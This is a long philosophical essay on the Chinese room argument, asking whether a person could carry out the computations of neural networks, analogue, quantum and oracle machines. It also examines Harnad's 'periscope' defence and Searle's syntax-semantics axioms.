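Clocks and cameras only supply a program with data, but other machines compute differently from the operator. A neural network has many simple units working at once, and an analogue computer works with quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltages. A quantum computer uses physical states that marks on paper cannot be in. An oracle machine, which exists only in theory, gets answers that no one could work out by following rules. A person can reproduce some of what each machine does.

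| Machine | Its outputs | Its steps | Its physical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel network | Yes | Yes, one unit at a time | No |
| Analogue computer | To any chosen precision | It has no separate steps | No |
| Quantum computer | Yes, with a source of random numbers | Only by calculating a description of each | No |
| Oracle machine | Not in general | All except consulting the oracle | Nobody has built one |

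### One operator for many units

In the simplest networks, each unit is either on or off, and each connection has a numerical weight. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), gives the example of a unit with three incoming connections, weighted 1, 2 and 3. When all three neighbours are on, its total input is 6. If the second weight is −2 instead, the total is 2. A unit turns on when its input reaches a threshold, so with a threshold of 4 this one would turn on in the first case but not the second.

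Connectionism, which models the mind with networks of this kind, became popular after Searle first published his argument. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle denied that it avoided the Chinese room argument. A serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can compute any function that a parallel machine can, and most researchers were already running their networks on serial machines. The man in the room can do whatever a serial machine does, so he can also compute whatever a network computes.

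Searle conflates two claims here. The first, that serial machines can compute the same functions as parallel ones, supports only the function reading of the premise. The second, that "any computation that can be done in parallel can be done in serial", is closer to the program reading. The second claim is true as well for networks whose units all change at the same moment, though the operator has to be careful.

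Suppose that units A and B swap states at each tick of a clock.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | on | off |
| Both change together | off | on |
| The operator changes A, then looks at A to change B | off | off |

The operator gets the wrong result because he has overwritten the state that B was supposed to copy. He gets the right result if he writes the new states on a fresh sheet and keeps the old one unchanged until he has finished. He can do this for any number of units, and his sheet will match the network at every tick. Some networks have no common tick, or have units that turn on only with a certain probability. Copeland explains that this randomness can stop a network from settling on a poor answer. The operator can toss coins to decide whether a unit turns on, and draw lots to decide which unit changes next. He still can't make two units change at once, so he does not reproduce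 the physical process.

### The Chinese gym

Searle also described a version that keeps the units separate. In his Chinese gym, men who speak only English fill a hall and do the work of the units and connections. Searle thinks the gym as a whole has no way to learn what a Chinese word means. In Copeland's more detailed description, the players pass each other green plastic tokens for connections that excite a unit and red ones for connections that inhibit it. Each player has a list of how many tokens to give to whom, and a trainer shouts changes to the lists.

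The gym adds little to the original room. In *Computational Grounding*, Roitblat points out in reply to Stevan Harnad that Searle could run around taking each player's place in turn. Harnad accepts the argument about the room but, on Roitblat's account, thinks that the gym understands, or at least might. Someone who thinks the crowd could understand Chinese but the runner could not has to say that it matters whether the players move at the same time.

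Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), answered that the players' ignorance is irrelevant, since no neuron understands English either. They also calculated how many people the gym would need. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand connections each, so a fair simulation, with a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, needs at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than ten thousand Earths. They still grant Searle's premise that people could run the simulation, but they reject his conclusion. If somebody did assemble such a crowd, with every pathway copied from a brain, the Churchlands would expect it to think, although they admit that it might not.

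Searle's reply concedes more than his description of the gym does. He allows that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, but says this "has nothing to do with computation". If the gym came to understand Chinese, he would attribute that to its physical features, not its program. It is not obvious how he could tell which was responsible, because the program determines which player hands tokens to which, and that pattern accounts for most of the gym's complexity.

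### Whether a network follows rules

The Churchlands have another reason to think networks escape the argument. A network turns one pattern of activity into another, and they deny that it does so by applying rules to symbols. It might learn to manipulate symbols, as people do, but that would be one skill among many. Churchland and Sejnowski, in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), likewise thought the brain's style of computation seemed very different from logical inference. If Searle's argument is about machines that apply rules to symbols, it does not apply to a machine that works differently.

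Whether it applies depends on which rules the Churchlands mean. The language model in the earlier calculation is a neural network, and nobody gave it rules for using Chinese characters. But the operator needs only the rules for the network's arithmetic, and following them doesn't help him understand Chinese.

Copeland's objections are stronger. He thinks it is a plain fallacy to infer from the fact that no player understands anything that the gym doesn't either. He also objects, as he would again in 2002, that Searle draws conclusions about a network from a simulation of it. Copeland allows one exception. A sufficiently exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so if such a simulation of the network did not understand Chinese, the network wouldn't either.

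Copeland denies that the gym could be an exact simulation. A network that could converse in Chinese might have as many as 10¹⁵ connections, and the properties of matter limit what it could be made of. If Searle stipulates that a crowd with tokens could manage it anyway, he is describing a world so unlike ours that Copeland no longer trusts his own intuitions about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland's 2002 essay also denies that connectionism implies that a room of people can simulate the brain.

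The number of connections is a practical difficulty, like the 33,000 years that the operator needs for one token. Only some networks also raise a problem of exactness. In a network that runs as software, every weight has a fixed number of digits, so a careful person can reproduce all its numbers exactly. Copeland is thinking of networks whose units can have any level of activity between 0 and 1, which he describes as devices that transform real numbers rather than the numerals that stand for them. A person with a pencil can work only with numerals, and most real numbers have no finite numeral.

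### Continuous quantities

Analogue computers raise this problem in a simple form. When a capacitor discharges through a resistor, its voltage falls at a rate proportional to the voltage that is left. With suitable units, the circuit solves the equation

dV/dt = −V,

where V is the voltage and t is the time. If V starts at 1, then after one unit of time it is 1/e, or about 0.36788, and it has passed through every value in between.

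The operator can approximate this by dividing the time into n equal steps and subtracting V/n from V at each step. His answer is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

| Steps | The operator's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34868 | 0.0192 |
| 100 | 0.36603 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.36770 | 0.0002 |

The man in the room can approximate an analogue circuit's behaviour to any accuracy required, since ten times as much work makes the error about ten times smaller. The circuit has no steps for him to reproduce.

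Roitblat thinks that a digital system that matches an analogue one to any desired precision implements it rather than merely imitating it. His example is a watch with digital workings and a display that shows moving hands. Anyone who wants to know the time can treat it as an analogue watch.

The watch shows that the two kinds of machine can be interchangeable for one undemanding purpose, telling the time. Damper's computer that manages a car engine is a better example. It simulates an older mechanical system and also does that system's job, adjusting the fuel mixture and timing. But it can do that job only because sensors and controls connect it to the engine. An operator who worked out the same adjustments on paper would not affect the engine.

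Real analogue machines also aren't as exact as the mathematics suggests. Teuscher and Sipper, in *Hypercomputation* (2002), doubt that infinitely precise machines are physically possible, and mention noise as a further obstacle. Suppose random noise changes the circuit's final voltage by about one part in a thousand. Two runs of the same circuit would then usually differ from each other by more than the operator's thousand-step answer differs from the ideal one. If understanding depended on digits smaller than the noise, the analogue machine couldn't reliably keep it either. In systems that magnify tiny differences, the operator's version would soon diverge from the machine's, but so would a second run of the machine. The operator would still produce a conversation that the machine could have had.

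A believer in analogue minds could answer that no particular digit matters, but that understanding requires a really continuous process. The Churchlands describe neurons as analogue because their firing rate varies continuously with their input. They also admired the artificial retina and cochlea built from analogue circuits by Carver Mead's group at Caltech, which responded in real time to real light and sound. The operator could calculate what the artificial retina would send to a brain, but his calculation would not respond to light. If a mind needs that sort of response, the process reading of the premise is false in a way that matters.

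A mind that worked by analogue computation would not be a program in the sense Searle attacked. In 1990 he defined strong AI as the claim that "thinking is merely the manipulation of formal symbols", and a falling voltage in an analogue computer is not symbol manipulation. But he also made the much broader claim that his argument "applies to any computational system". Copeland points out that if Searle's arguments about networks worked, they would refute more than strong AI, because they would show that no connectionist machine could think.

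If an operator's ignorance were enough to show that a machine doesn't understand, it would also come close to showing that brains don't understand. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate brain processes accurately "down to the last synapse". The operator could run the same simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain by hand, and he would understand no Chinese, although the speaker would. Searle has a good explanation for this, which is that a brain's understanding doesn't come from its computations alone. But then an operator's ignorance is evidence about another machine only if that machine is supposed to understand solely because of its computations and the operator carries out the same ones. An analogue theory of mind can deny both conditions.

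### Fifty qubits on paper

Quantum computers have separate steps, but the operator can't perform them on paper and can only calculate what they would do. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Describing a qubit, its quantum counterpart, takes two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, and the squared magnitude of each is the probability that measuring the qubit gives the corresponding value. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits need 2ⁿ.

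One basic operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a 0 into a state with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. It turns a 1 into a state with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. If a qubit starts as 0 and goes through the gate twice, it can reach each final value by two routes, and the operator adds up their contributions:

- amplitude for 0: ½ + ½ = 1
- amplitude for 1: ½ − ½ = 0

The two routes to 1 cancel each other out, so the qubit is certain to end as 0. After one gate it was as random as a tossed coin, but a second toss never makes a coin certain to land heads. The operator has worked this out correctly with fractions, but nothing in his room has been in the state they describe.

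Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.13 quadrillion. If the operator writes each as a pair of five-digit numbers on the same kind of pages he used for Mistral's parameters, they fill some 15 billion volumes, about two thousand times as many as the parameters did. A single gate can change every amplitude, which takes him about 360 million years at ten seconds each. Every additional qubit doubles the work. Three hundred qubits would have more amplitudes than the visible universe has atoms.

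He can save paper by taking longer. Instead of listing all the amplitudes, he can follow one route through the gates, add its contribution to a running total, rub out his working and start on the next. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of gates, but he only ever needs enough paper for one route and the total. Unlike Block's table of conversations, then, a quantum computer does not force him to find a larger universe, only to live for an absurdly long time. His disadvantage does grow with the size of the problem, whereas with a language model he was slower by a roughly constant factor. (As far as anyone knows it grows exponentially, but nobody has proved that it must.)

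The man in the room cannot work out the result of a quantum measurement from rules alone. He can calculate that a result has a probability of 30 per cent, but he needs a random number to decide whether to write it down. He can usually get one by tossing coins, and if the program requires genuine randomness, somebody can pass him numbers from a radioactive source.

Quantum machines can coordinate answers given in separate places in a way that people working with pencils cannot, even if they flip coins. Suppose two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit and answer with a bit, without communicating. They win by giving different answers when both received 1 and matching answers otherwise. Whatever they plan beforehand, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time on average, but if they share a pair of qubits in a suitable entangled state, they can win about 85 per cent. A single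 operator can easily reproduce the answers because he sees both bits before answering, but he cannot reproduce the way the machine produces them in two places at once.

None of this lets a quantum computer compute a function that the operator could not. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who looks to quantum theory to explain consciousness, therefore needs something stronger than a quantum computer. He thinks that human understanding depends on physics that no Turing machine could simulate.

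### Turing's oracle

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described a machine that would compute more than a person can. It is a Turing machine with one extra basic operation. The machine writes a question on its tape between two marker symbols and enters a special state. A component called an oracle then puts it into one of two other states, which stand for the answers 1 and 0. Turing did not explain how the oracle worked. He wanted such machines for classifying mathematical problems and did not intend them to be built.

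An oracle could answer questions about which Turing machines eventually halt. Number all the Turing machines, and let H(x, y) be 1 if machine x halts when it starts with the number y on its tape, and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose some Turing machine could compute H. Then someone could use it to build another Turing machine, D, which takes a number x and works out H(x, x). If H(x, x) is 1, D runs forever, and if H(x, x) is 0, D halts. D has its own number, d. When D starts with d on its tape, it halts if and only if H(d, d) is 0, but H(d, d) is 0 only if D doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so no Turing machine computes H.

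In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* (1998), Copeland used oracle machines against the Chinese room argument. He argued that, for all anyone knew, the brain might be an oracle machine. It would then still be a digital machine with a finite program, and functionalism would be true, because an oracle machine is defined without reference to what it is made of. Searle's story could not refute this theory, for the following reason.

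1. The story requires a clerk who can carry out every operation in the program by hand.
2. If a clerk could carry out every operation of an oracle machine by rote, he could compute whatever it computes.
3. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine could then compute it too.
4. But an oracle machine can compute H, and no Turing machine can.

The clerk therefore cannot carry out every operation, and the function reading of the premise fails like the other two. Copeland finds programs that Searle's argument can't cover by using the same thesis that Searle had cited to show that the argument covered every program.

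Copeland traces Searle's mistake to a misstatement of the Church–Turing thesis. In 1992 Searle took the thesis to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. An oracle machine works in definite steps, but a digital computer can't simulate it. Copeland calls the mistake the Church–Turing fallacy, and says the Churchlands also make it when they write that a standard computer with enough time and memory could compute "any rule-governed input-output function". In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, he says that neither Turing nor Church claimed that machines could compute only what Turing machines compute.

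### Giving the operator an oracle

Searle might reply that the operator could have an oracle too. The operator already gets the time from a slip of paper, and he could receive a 1 or a 0 the same way whenever the rules required him to ask a question. He could then keep the conversation going, but it is hard to believe that receiving ones and zeros would teach him Chinese.

It is reasonable to doubt this, but the doubt is weaker than the original argument. The time is only data, whereas consulting the oracle is one of the program's operations. The operator would no longer be doing everything the computer does, because a box whose workings nobody has explained would be doing some of the computing.

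The operator could manage without the box if conversations had a maximum length, such as a million characters. There would then be finitely many possible conversations, so a machine that always eventually replies would make only finitely many queries to its oracle across all of them. A finite list of ones and zeros would answer every query. There is no general method for compiling such lists, but each is just a string of symbols, and the operator's rule book could happen to contain the right one. He would then give the same replies as the machine. Whether he would be running its program is the same dispute as before, since he would look up answers where the machine consults an oracle.

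The operator could also answer the oracle's questions himself if he could work faster and faster. If his first step took one second, the next half a second, the next a quarter, and so on, he would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find H(x, y), he would write down a 0, run machine x on y, and change the 0 to a 1 if the machine halted. After two seconds he would have the answer, having used only steps that a clerk can follow. Philosophers who require only that the operator be logically possible may accept him, but the laws of nature don't allow people to work like this. He would need still stranger abilities to replace stronger oracles, such as one that determines whether any machine equipped with the first oracle will halt.

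### Whether brains could be oracle machines

Nobody has found an oracle in the brain or anywhere else. Teuscher and Sipper reported in 2002 that nobody had built a machine that computes more than a Turing machine, and that most designs relied on infinite precision or tried to compute the infinite in a finite time. The idea of an oracle is not contradictory, however. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, show that arguments like the one about D lead to a contradiction only for a type of machine that can solve its own version of the problem. An oracle for Turing machines does not have to answer questions about machines that contain oracles.

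Copeland says only that whether an oracle machine can be built is an empirical question. He points out that when Turing described the universal machine in 1936, it was far from clear that anyone could build one of those either. Turing once dismissed the idea of building a universal machine, saying it would have to be as big as the Albert Hall.

No amount of conversation, however, could show that a brain was an oracle machine. A person says and does only finitely many things in a lifetime, and some Turing machine can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, if only by storing it. The evidence would have to come from physics, perhaps from a well-confirmed theory that some process in neurons has results no Turing machine can compute. No such theory exists at present.

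Penrose thinks that human mathematicians can do something no Turing machine can, but his argument gives Copeland little support. He argues that mathematicians do not discover truths by following any procedure that they could know to be reliable and that a Turing machine could carry out. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to oracle machines and to machines with stronger oracles, and he calls the result "rather alarming". Copeland takes this extension as a reason to suspect the argument, which, if sound, rules out the theory Copeland wants to keep open.

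Searle can also reply that he was never talking about oracle machines. His opponents thought that ordinary computers could understand, and in 1980 he aimed the argument at Turing-machine simulations of the mind, so oracle machines are not counterexamples to his claim. He can't exclude them by saying that his target was digital computers, because an oracle machine is digital too. He also has to give up his later claim that the argument refutes strong AI "in any form". The Chinese room gives no reason to reject a theory that the mind is a program with an operation no person can perform, even if there is little reason to believe that theory.

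### Computation tied to its hardware

Some recent work makes a different kind of exception, for computation that is tied to its hardware. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed training neural networks on cheap analogue hardware whose components all differ slightly. Each network would learn to use the peculiarities of its own components, so its weights would be useless in any other machine and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation". In 2025 Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued for "biological computationalism", the view that brains compute through discrete events and continuous changes that influence each other at every scale. They think that software and hardware cannot be separated in this kind of computing, and that consciousness may depend on it.

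A person could not carry out either kind of computation on paper. He could measure the components of Hinton's machine and calculate its behaviour approximately, but he would be simulating one particular object, and there is no program that he and the machine could both run. The premise that computation is human-executable is false if it covers these cases. This does not support strong AI, however, because the theories also give up implementation-independence, which strong AI requires.

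Harnad's version of the question suits these theories better. He asks whether what produces consciousness could be hardware-independent computation, and answers that part of it might be, but not all of it. Searle could accept that answer, because he thought that brains carry out programs and denied only that this is enough to give them minds.

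## The person as a witness to the absence of understanding

To refute strong AI, Searle needs only a system that runs the program without understanding Chinese, and it could be made of anything. In a 2010 restatement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he offers himself as one example of such a system ("A system, me, for example"). The reason to choose a person is that he can say whether he understands. In other ways a person is an awkward choice, because people are slow, can't turn light into digits by following rules for symbols, and can't consult an oracle.

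The psychologist Stevan Harnad has given the fullest defence of this choice. He edited the journal that published Searle's article, and was unimpressed by the argument when he first read it. In the 1980s he wrote a critique of Searle, but Searle told him that they agreed on the essential point.

### Searle's periscope

Nobody can normally check whether another being has a mind. People judge one another by appearance and behaviour, which are good evidence but never as certain as their knowledge of their own experience. To be certain, they would have to become the other being, which seems impossible.

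Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, argues that strong AI creates one exception. If understanding is nothing more than a computational state, anyone who gets into the same computational state as a computer must share any understanding the computer has, and can check whether it is there. He calls this "Searle's Periscope". The argument has five premises, where P is again the program that is supposed to produce understanding.

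1. Understanding Chinese is a computational state, so running P is enough for it.
2. Computational states are implementation-independent. If one system understands Chinese because it runs P, so does every other system that runs P.
3. A person who knows no Chinese could run P, and could be the whole of the system that runs it.
4. Understanding a language is a conscious state, so a person can tell whether he has it and can truthfully report it.
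5. A person running P would report that he understood no Chinese.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 together imply that some system runs P without understanding Chinese. Premise 2 then implies that no other system can understand Chinese by running P, which contradicts premise 1.

Without premise 2, the operator's report would apply only to him, and a computer might understand because it is made of silicon. Harnad thinks believers in strong AI can't say this, because calling the computer the right kind of implementation and Searle the wrong kind concedes that the hardware matters. Without premise 3, the operator and the computer would still be alike if he ran P, but he could never run it to check. The periscope therefore needs both implementation-independence and human-executability.

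Harnad says little in support of premise 3. He dismisses the objection that Searle would be "too slow or inept" to run the program, because that is not a problem in principle. This is a fair answer to the complaint that each token would take 33,000 years of arithmetic, but it doesn't answer Sprevak or Copeland, whose objections are about what a person could do in principle.

Premise 2 also leaves open how much two systems must have in common. The computer scientist William Rapaport, reviewing the 2002 book that contains Harnad's essay, asked whether "equivalent" implementations need only the same inputs and outputs, or also the same algorithms and data structures. If the same inputs and outputs are enough, a person will get into the required state under the function reading of the premise, but many believers in strong AI deny that such a loose match could settle whether a system understands.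 Requiring a closer match makes it more plausible that the shared state is understanding, but less certain that a person can get into it.

### What the periscope can't reach

The periscope works only on a system that is supposed to have a mind purely because of its computations. Harnad explained why in 1989, using the example of a robot that is supposed to see. Suppose its camera turns light from an apple into digits, a computer processes them, and motors move a hand towards the apple. If the operator takes over only the computer's work, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so unsurprisingly he sees no apple. If he also takes over the camera's work, by looking at the scene himself, he does see the apple. In neither case does he do everything the robot does and still fail to see.

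Harnad extends the exemption to any system with a part that does something other than compute, even if the system only exchanges written messages. A person could not be the whole of such a system, so his failure to understand would not show that the system doesn't understand. The exemption does not help strong AI, because anyone who says that understanding needs the noncomputational part has given up premise 1.

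Harnad therefore draws a narrower conclusion than Searle, ruling out only theories on which the mind is nothing but computation. He denies that the argument obliges anyone to study the brain. He prefers robots that combine symbols with sensors and neural networks, and the Chinese room gives him no reason to think such a robot would lack a mind.

On this account, the periscope seems to fail only where strong AI has already been abandoned. Oracle machines are a possible exception, because it doesn't matter what they are made of, yet no person can be one. Someone who thinks understanding comes from running an oracle machine's program can keep premises 1 and 2, and no person could run the program and report not understanding. Harnad could answer that an oracle is not computational, so this theory is just another hybrid. But if his reason is that no person could do by rule what the oracle does,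 he has made premise 3 true by definition, and strong AI becomes a claim only about computations people can carry out.

### Whether the operator could be wrong about himself

Premise 4 matters more than Searle admitted. Harnad says the force of the argument "depends completely" on understanding being a conscious state, and complains that Searle obscured this by talking about intentionality instead. A critic could therefore say that the operator understands Chinese unconsciously.

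Harnad replies that unconscious mental states make sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that even then they "had better be brief". Someone who can't recall a phone number may find that his fingers can still dial it. But someone who wrote to a pen-pal for a lifetime without ever knowing what the letters said would be more like a sleepwalker. Harnad's first point rules out unconscious understanding in a toaster, but not in the operator, who is conscious. Only the point about brevity applies to the operator, and it is a judgement about what people are willing to call understanding.

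In *Nixin' goes to china* (2002), the philosopher Larry Hauser calls Searle's argument totally ineffective even against the claim that thought is essentially computation. According to Rapaport, Hauser thinks the argument relies on a "dubious" principle that gives people special authority when they deny that they understand something. Searle could understand Chinese even if it seems to him that he doesn't.

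Rapaport agrees, and compares the operator to a beginner in a second language who laboriously works out what he has heard and what to say next. The beginner might say he doesn't understand the language, while the native speaker he is talking to says the beginner does. Rapaport thinks the native speaker's judgement should prevail.

A beginner who says he hardly understands a word of a language is underestimating himself if he can still pass the salt when someone asks for it, or tell a friend roughly what a conversation was about. The operator can do neither in Chinese. If someone asks him in English whether the last story was about a hamburger or a funeral, he can only guess. Since anyone could confirm his report by testing him, Searle doesn't have to claim that people are infallible about what they understand. The tests make it hard to believe that the English speaker understands Chinese,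 though they don't rule out that something else in the room does.

### Whether he is the right one to ask

In *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel imagines a room with two slots. The operator answers questions from the English slot as he normally would, and questions from the Chinese slot by following the rule book. After a conversation in Chinese about burgers, someone posts "Do you know what we've been discussing?" through both slots, in the appropriate language. The operator replies in English that he suspected this was some sort of language program, but the Chinese reply is "Of course I know."

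Zinbiel objects that Searle uses the operator as a proxy for the room. The operator forms his opinion in his own brain, from what he knew before he came in, and the rule book plays no part in it. He has handled every step of the program, but this gives him a poor view of the whole, as if he had to review a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

The operator's report might not settle whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but the Chinese reply, "Of course I know", is no better as evidence. A rule book that produced fluent conversation without any understanding would produce the same reply, and the same words could be printed on a card. Anyone who wants to rely on the reply must first decide whether something in the room understands it.

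The philosopher David Cole reversed the situation in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, including when its neighbours released chemicals onto it. The neurons would find it implausible that their combined activity produced someone who understood English, since none of them did. Even if they all thought only in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and not Chinese.

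David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by imagining a brain changed in stages. Tiny demons replace a person's neurons, and each demon sends the signals its neuron would have sent. Neighbouring demons then begin to merge their jobs, so that one demon tracks the states of two neurons on paper. Eventually a single demon runs around the skull, updating an enormous number of paper slips. Chalmers argues that the person's conscious experience would survive, whatever the demon itself experiences, because the pattern of causes and effects among the neurons' states stays the same.

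The demon does the same job as Searle's operator, but the story starts with a mind that nobody doubts. Searle can still say that the mind disappears along the way, since he thinks neurons have causal powers that the demons' signals leave out. But the demon's report would not help him show this, because whether or not the person was still conscious, the demon would say that he was only updating slips of paper.

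Harnad dismisses the idea of a second mind inside an operator who has memorised the program. He calls it ad hoc and says that such speculation could save even creationism. He grants that the Chinese room argument is only the most plausible prediction from what we know, not a proof.

Whether a second mind is ad hoc depends on what the believer in strong AI claimed in the first place. In the version used so far, any x that runs P thereby understands Chinese. The operator who has memorised P is such an x, so his report counts against the claim. But the believer might have held that

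∃P ∀x (if x runs P, then some y thereby understands Chinese),

where y may or may not be the same as x. Someone who held this from the start isn't inventing a second mind to rescue a failed theory. The operator's report shows only that he is not y. Searle could fairly complain that this version makes strong AI much harder to test, because nobody who runs P can find out from his own experience whether it is true.

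In a published exchange with Harnad and others in 1992, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes gave another reason to disqualify the operator. He argued that a real implementation of a program must be mindless and mechanical, like a computer, so Searle doesn't implement the program. Ned Block, who also took part, saw no reason why an implementation with a mind would not be a real one. Hayes's condition is close to Fodor's, but it would weaken Harnad's defence more. A witness has to be conscious, so if only mindless things can do the work of running a program, no program could have a witness.

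### An experiment with letters

In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tested a small version of the Chinese room on real people. He used the arithmetic of a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which adding or multiplying any two gives another number in the set. With the five numbers from 0 to 4, for example, counting starts again at 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so if A to E stood for 0 to 4, this rule would become "D and E give C". His participants first worked from a table of rules and eventually knew them by heart, as Searle's operator does when he leaves the room.

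The participants who hadn't been told what the letters meant mastered the rules but didn't report any knowledge of the letters' meaning. This fits Searle's story, but it doesn't test the virtual mind reply, which also implies that the operator will report no understanding. Kaernbach therefore also compared these participants' reaction times on different problems with those of a control group who knew about the numbers. If both groups were slower on similar problems, the uninformed participants might have had some grasp of the numbers without being aware of it.

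The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain this by how much the participants had to hold in memory and by response priming, in which an earlier event prepares a person to give a particular response. Both effects come from handling the letters, regardless of what the letters mean. He found no trace of hidden knowledge of the numbers.

The experiment is good evidence that people can memorise rules and follow them well without learning what the symbols stand for, but it is weak evidence against virtual minds. Those who believe in virtual minds expect one only from a program rich enough to hold a conversation, so they have no reason to expect a short table of letters to produce a mind that understands numbers. Kaernbach could test his participants only because they could learn the whole program, and nobody could learn the kind of program that strong AI is about.

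### Crowds, mills and water pipes

Searle could avoid doubts about whether a person can run P by choosing another system from his list. Several candidates were available before 1980, although their inventors mostly had other purposes.

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until someone could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something other than a machine. His visitor has even less evidence than Searle's operator, because he only looks at the parts and does none of their work. The same inspection would also fail to find perception in a brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a visitor walking between the neurons of a gigantic brain would see squirts of neurotransmitter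 at best.

In Anatoly Mickevich's story about the stadium of students, the hero concludes that they have "proven" that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. But each student did only a small part of the work. The 2002 collection has a similar story by Taylor, in which many slaves carry out the algorithm for Chinese. Rapaport notes that none of them can say what Searle says in the room. Each slave can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but he can't add that he ran the program.

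Other stories about crowds were about pain. At MIT in 1974, Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose inner workings were offices full of people, connected by telephone lines. If pain is whatever plays a certain causal role, and the office staff fill that role between them, the robot is in real pain while everyone inside gets on with business as usual. In 1978 Ned Block gave the work to the whole population of China. Each citizen has a list of numbers to call when the phone rings, and nobody needs to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists reproduce the pattern of firing among the neurons of someone in pain. (With about a billion citizens and a hundred billion neurons, each citizen would have to stand in for about a hundred neurons.)

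In his 2002 essay on the Chinese room, Roger Penrose imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing. He found it very implausible that this would create an understanding separate from the inhabitants' own awareness.

Searle's water-pipe example goes further because it has almost no people in it. He introduced it in 1980 to answer the suggestion that a program might understand Chinese if it simulated the neurons of a Chinese speaker. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and a man opens and closes valves as the program directs. When he has turned the right taps, the answer in Chinese comes out at the far end. Searle says that the man certainly doesn't understand Chinese, "and neither do the water pipes". The man could report his own lack of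 understanding, but Searle had no such testimony for the pipes. The example doesn't need the man either, since a motor could turn the taps.

| What runs the program | What it can do that one operator can't | Who can report on it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | – | The operator, who did every step |
| A crowd | Many steps at once | Each member, but only on a small part |
| Water pipes or a mill | Run without anyone following rules | Nobody |

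With the pipes, Searle can replace the premise that every computation is human-executable with the claim that pipes could run P. Believers in strong AI would find that claim hard to deny, because implementation-independence is their own doctrine. Hauser's encyclopedia article says that functionalists generally concede that outlandish systems could run programs, and it mentions a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum designed in 1976 from toilet paper and small stones. The pipes don't rescue the argument if the computation requires an oracle, because nobody knows how to build one from pipes either.

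The drawback is that premises 4 and 5 no longer apply. Searle can't question the pipes directly, and if he sent a question through the program, the answer would be as hard to interpret as the one from the Chinese slot. The argument then rests only on the conviction that no such contraption could understand anything, which not all philosophers share. The Churchlands, for instance, expected that a large enough crowd would think. Hauser describes intuitions even about the original room as "irremediably at loggerheads".

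Searle could try to support the conviction with his remarks about robots. He conceded that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop if we could explain its behaviour without supposing that it had a mind, especially if we knew that it ran a formal program. The pipes are a clear case, because anyone can see how they produce their answers. But a complete account of a person's neurons might also explain everything he says in Chinese, and nobody would conclude that he didn't understand it. Searle's answer is that he knows from his own experience that a brain can produce understanding. But he has no experience of being a system of water pipes, so he can't know in the same way that they produce none.

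## The argument from syntax and semantics without the room

Searle had another argument against strong AI, in which nobody runs a program at all. It appeared in his book *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), and in *Scientific American* in 1990 Searle laid it out as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
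4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Syntax covers the symbols' shapes and the rules for handling them, and semantics covers what the symbols mean or are about.

If the axioms are true, it doesn't matter whether a person could run every program by hand. The argument would apply to an oracle machine as much as to Schank's story programs, because an oracle machine also works on symbols. Few people dispute the second axiom, since a thought about an election is about something. Whether Searle can do without the premise that a person could run every program therefore depends on his reasons for the other two axioms.

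### What the third axiom has to cover

On their most natural reading, the axioms don't imply the conclusion. Being a whole number isn't sufficient for being even, but being a multiple of four is, and every multiple of four is a whole number. Hauser (1997) points out in *Searle's Chinese Box* that the right programs may likewise have meaning even if some formal systems lack it. Searle can't fix this by claiming that nothing with a syntax has a semantics, because every English sentence has both.

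Hauser's repair is to make the third axiom a claim about every formal property. If F is any formal property and S is the property of having semantic content, the axiom becomes

∀F ¬□∀x (if x has F, then x has S),

where □ means "necessarily". In words, for any formal property, something could have it without having any content. If running the program P is a formal property, then something could run P without having any content, and so without having a mind. The argument is now valid.

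The repaired axiom, like the denial of strong AI, has to hold for every program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the Chinese room is the evidence for this axiom. If it is, Searle again needs the premise that a human could execute any program, because an operator with one rule book shows at most that one formal property is not sufficient for semantics.

### How the room and the axioms support each other

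Searle was inconsistent about the room's purpose. In 1988 he wrote that the story was meant to "remind us of a conceptual truth that we knew all along". In 1990 he introduced the third axiom as the point the room had "demonstrated", but a few lines later called it true by definition "at one level". In 1992 he said the argument rests on a "simple logical truth", which would make the room only an illustration.

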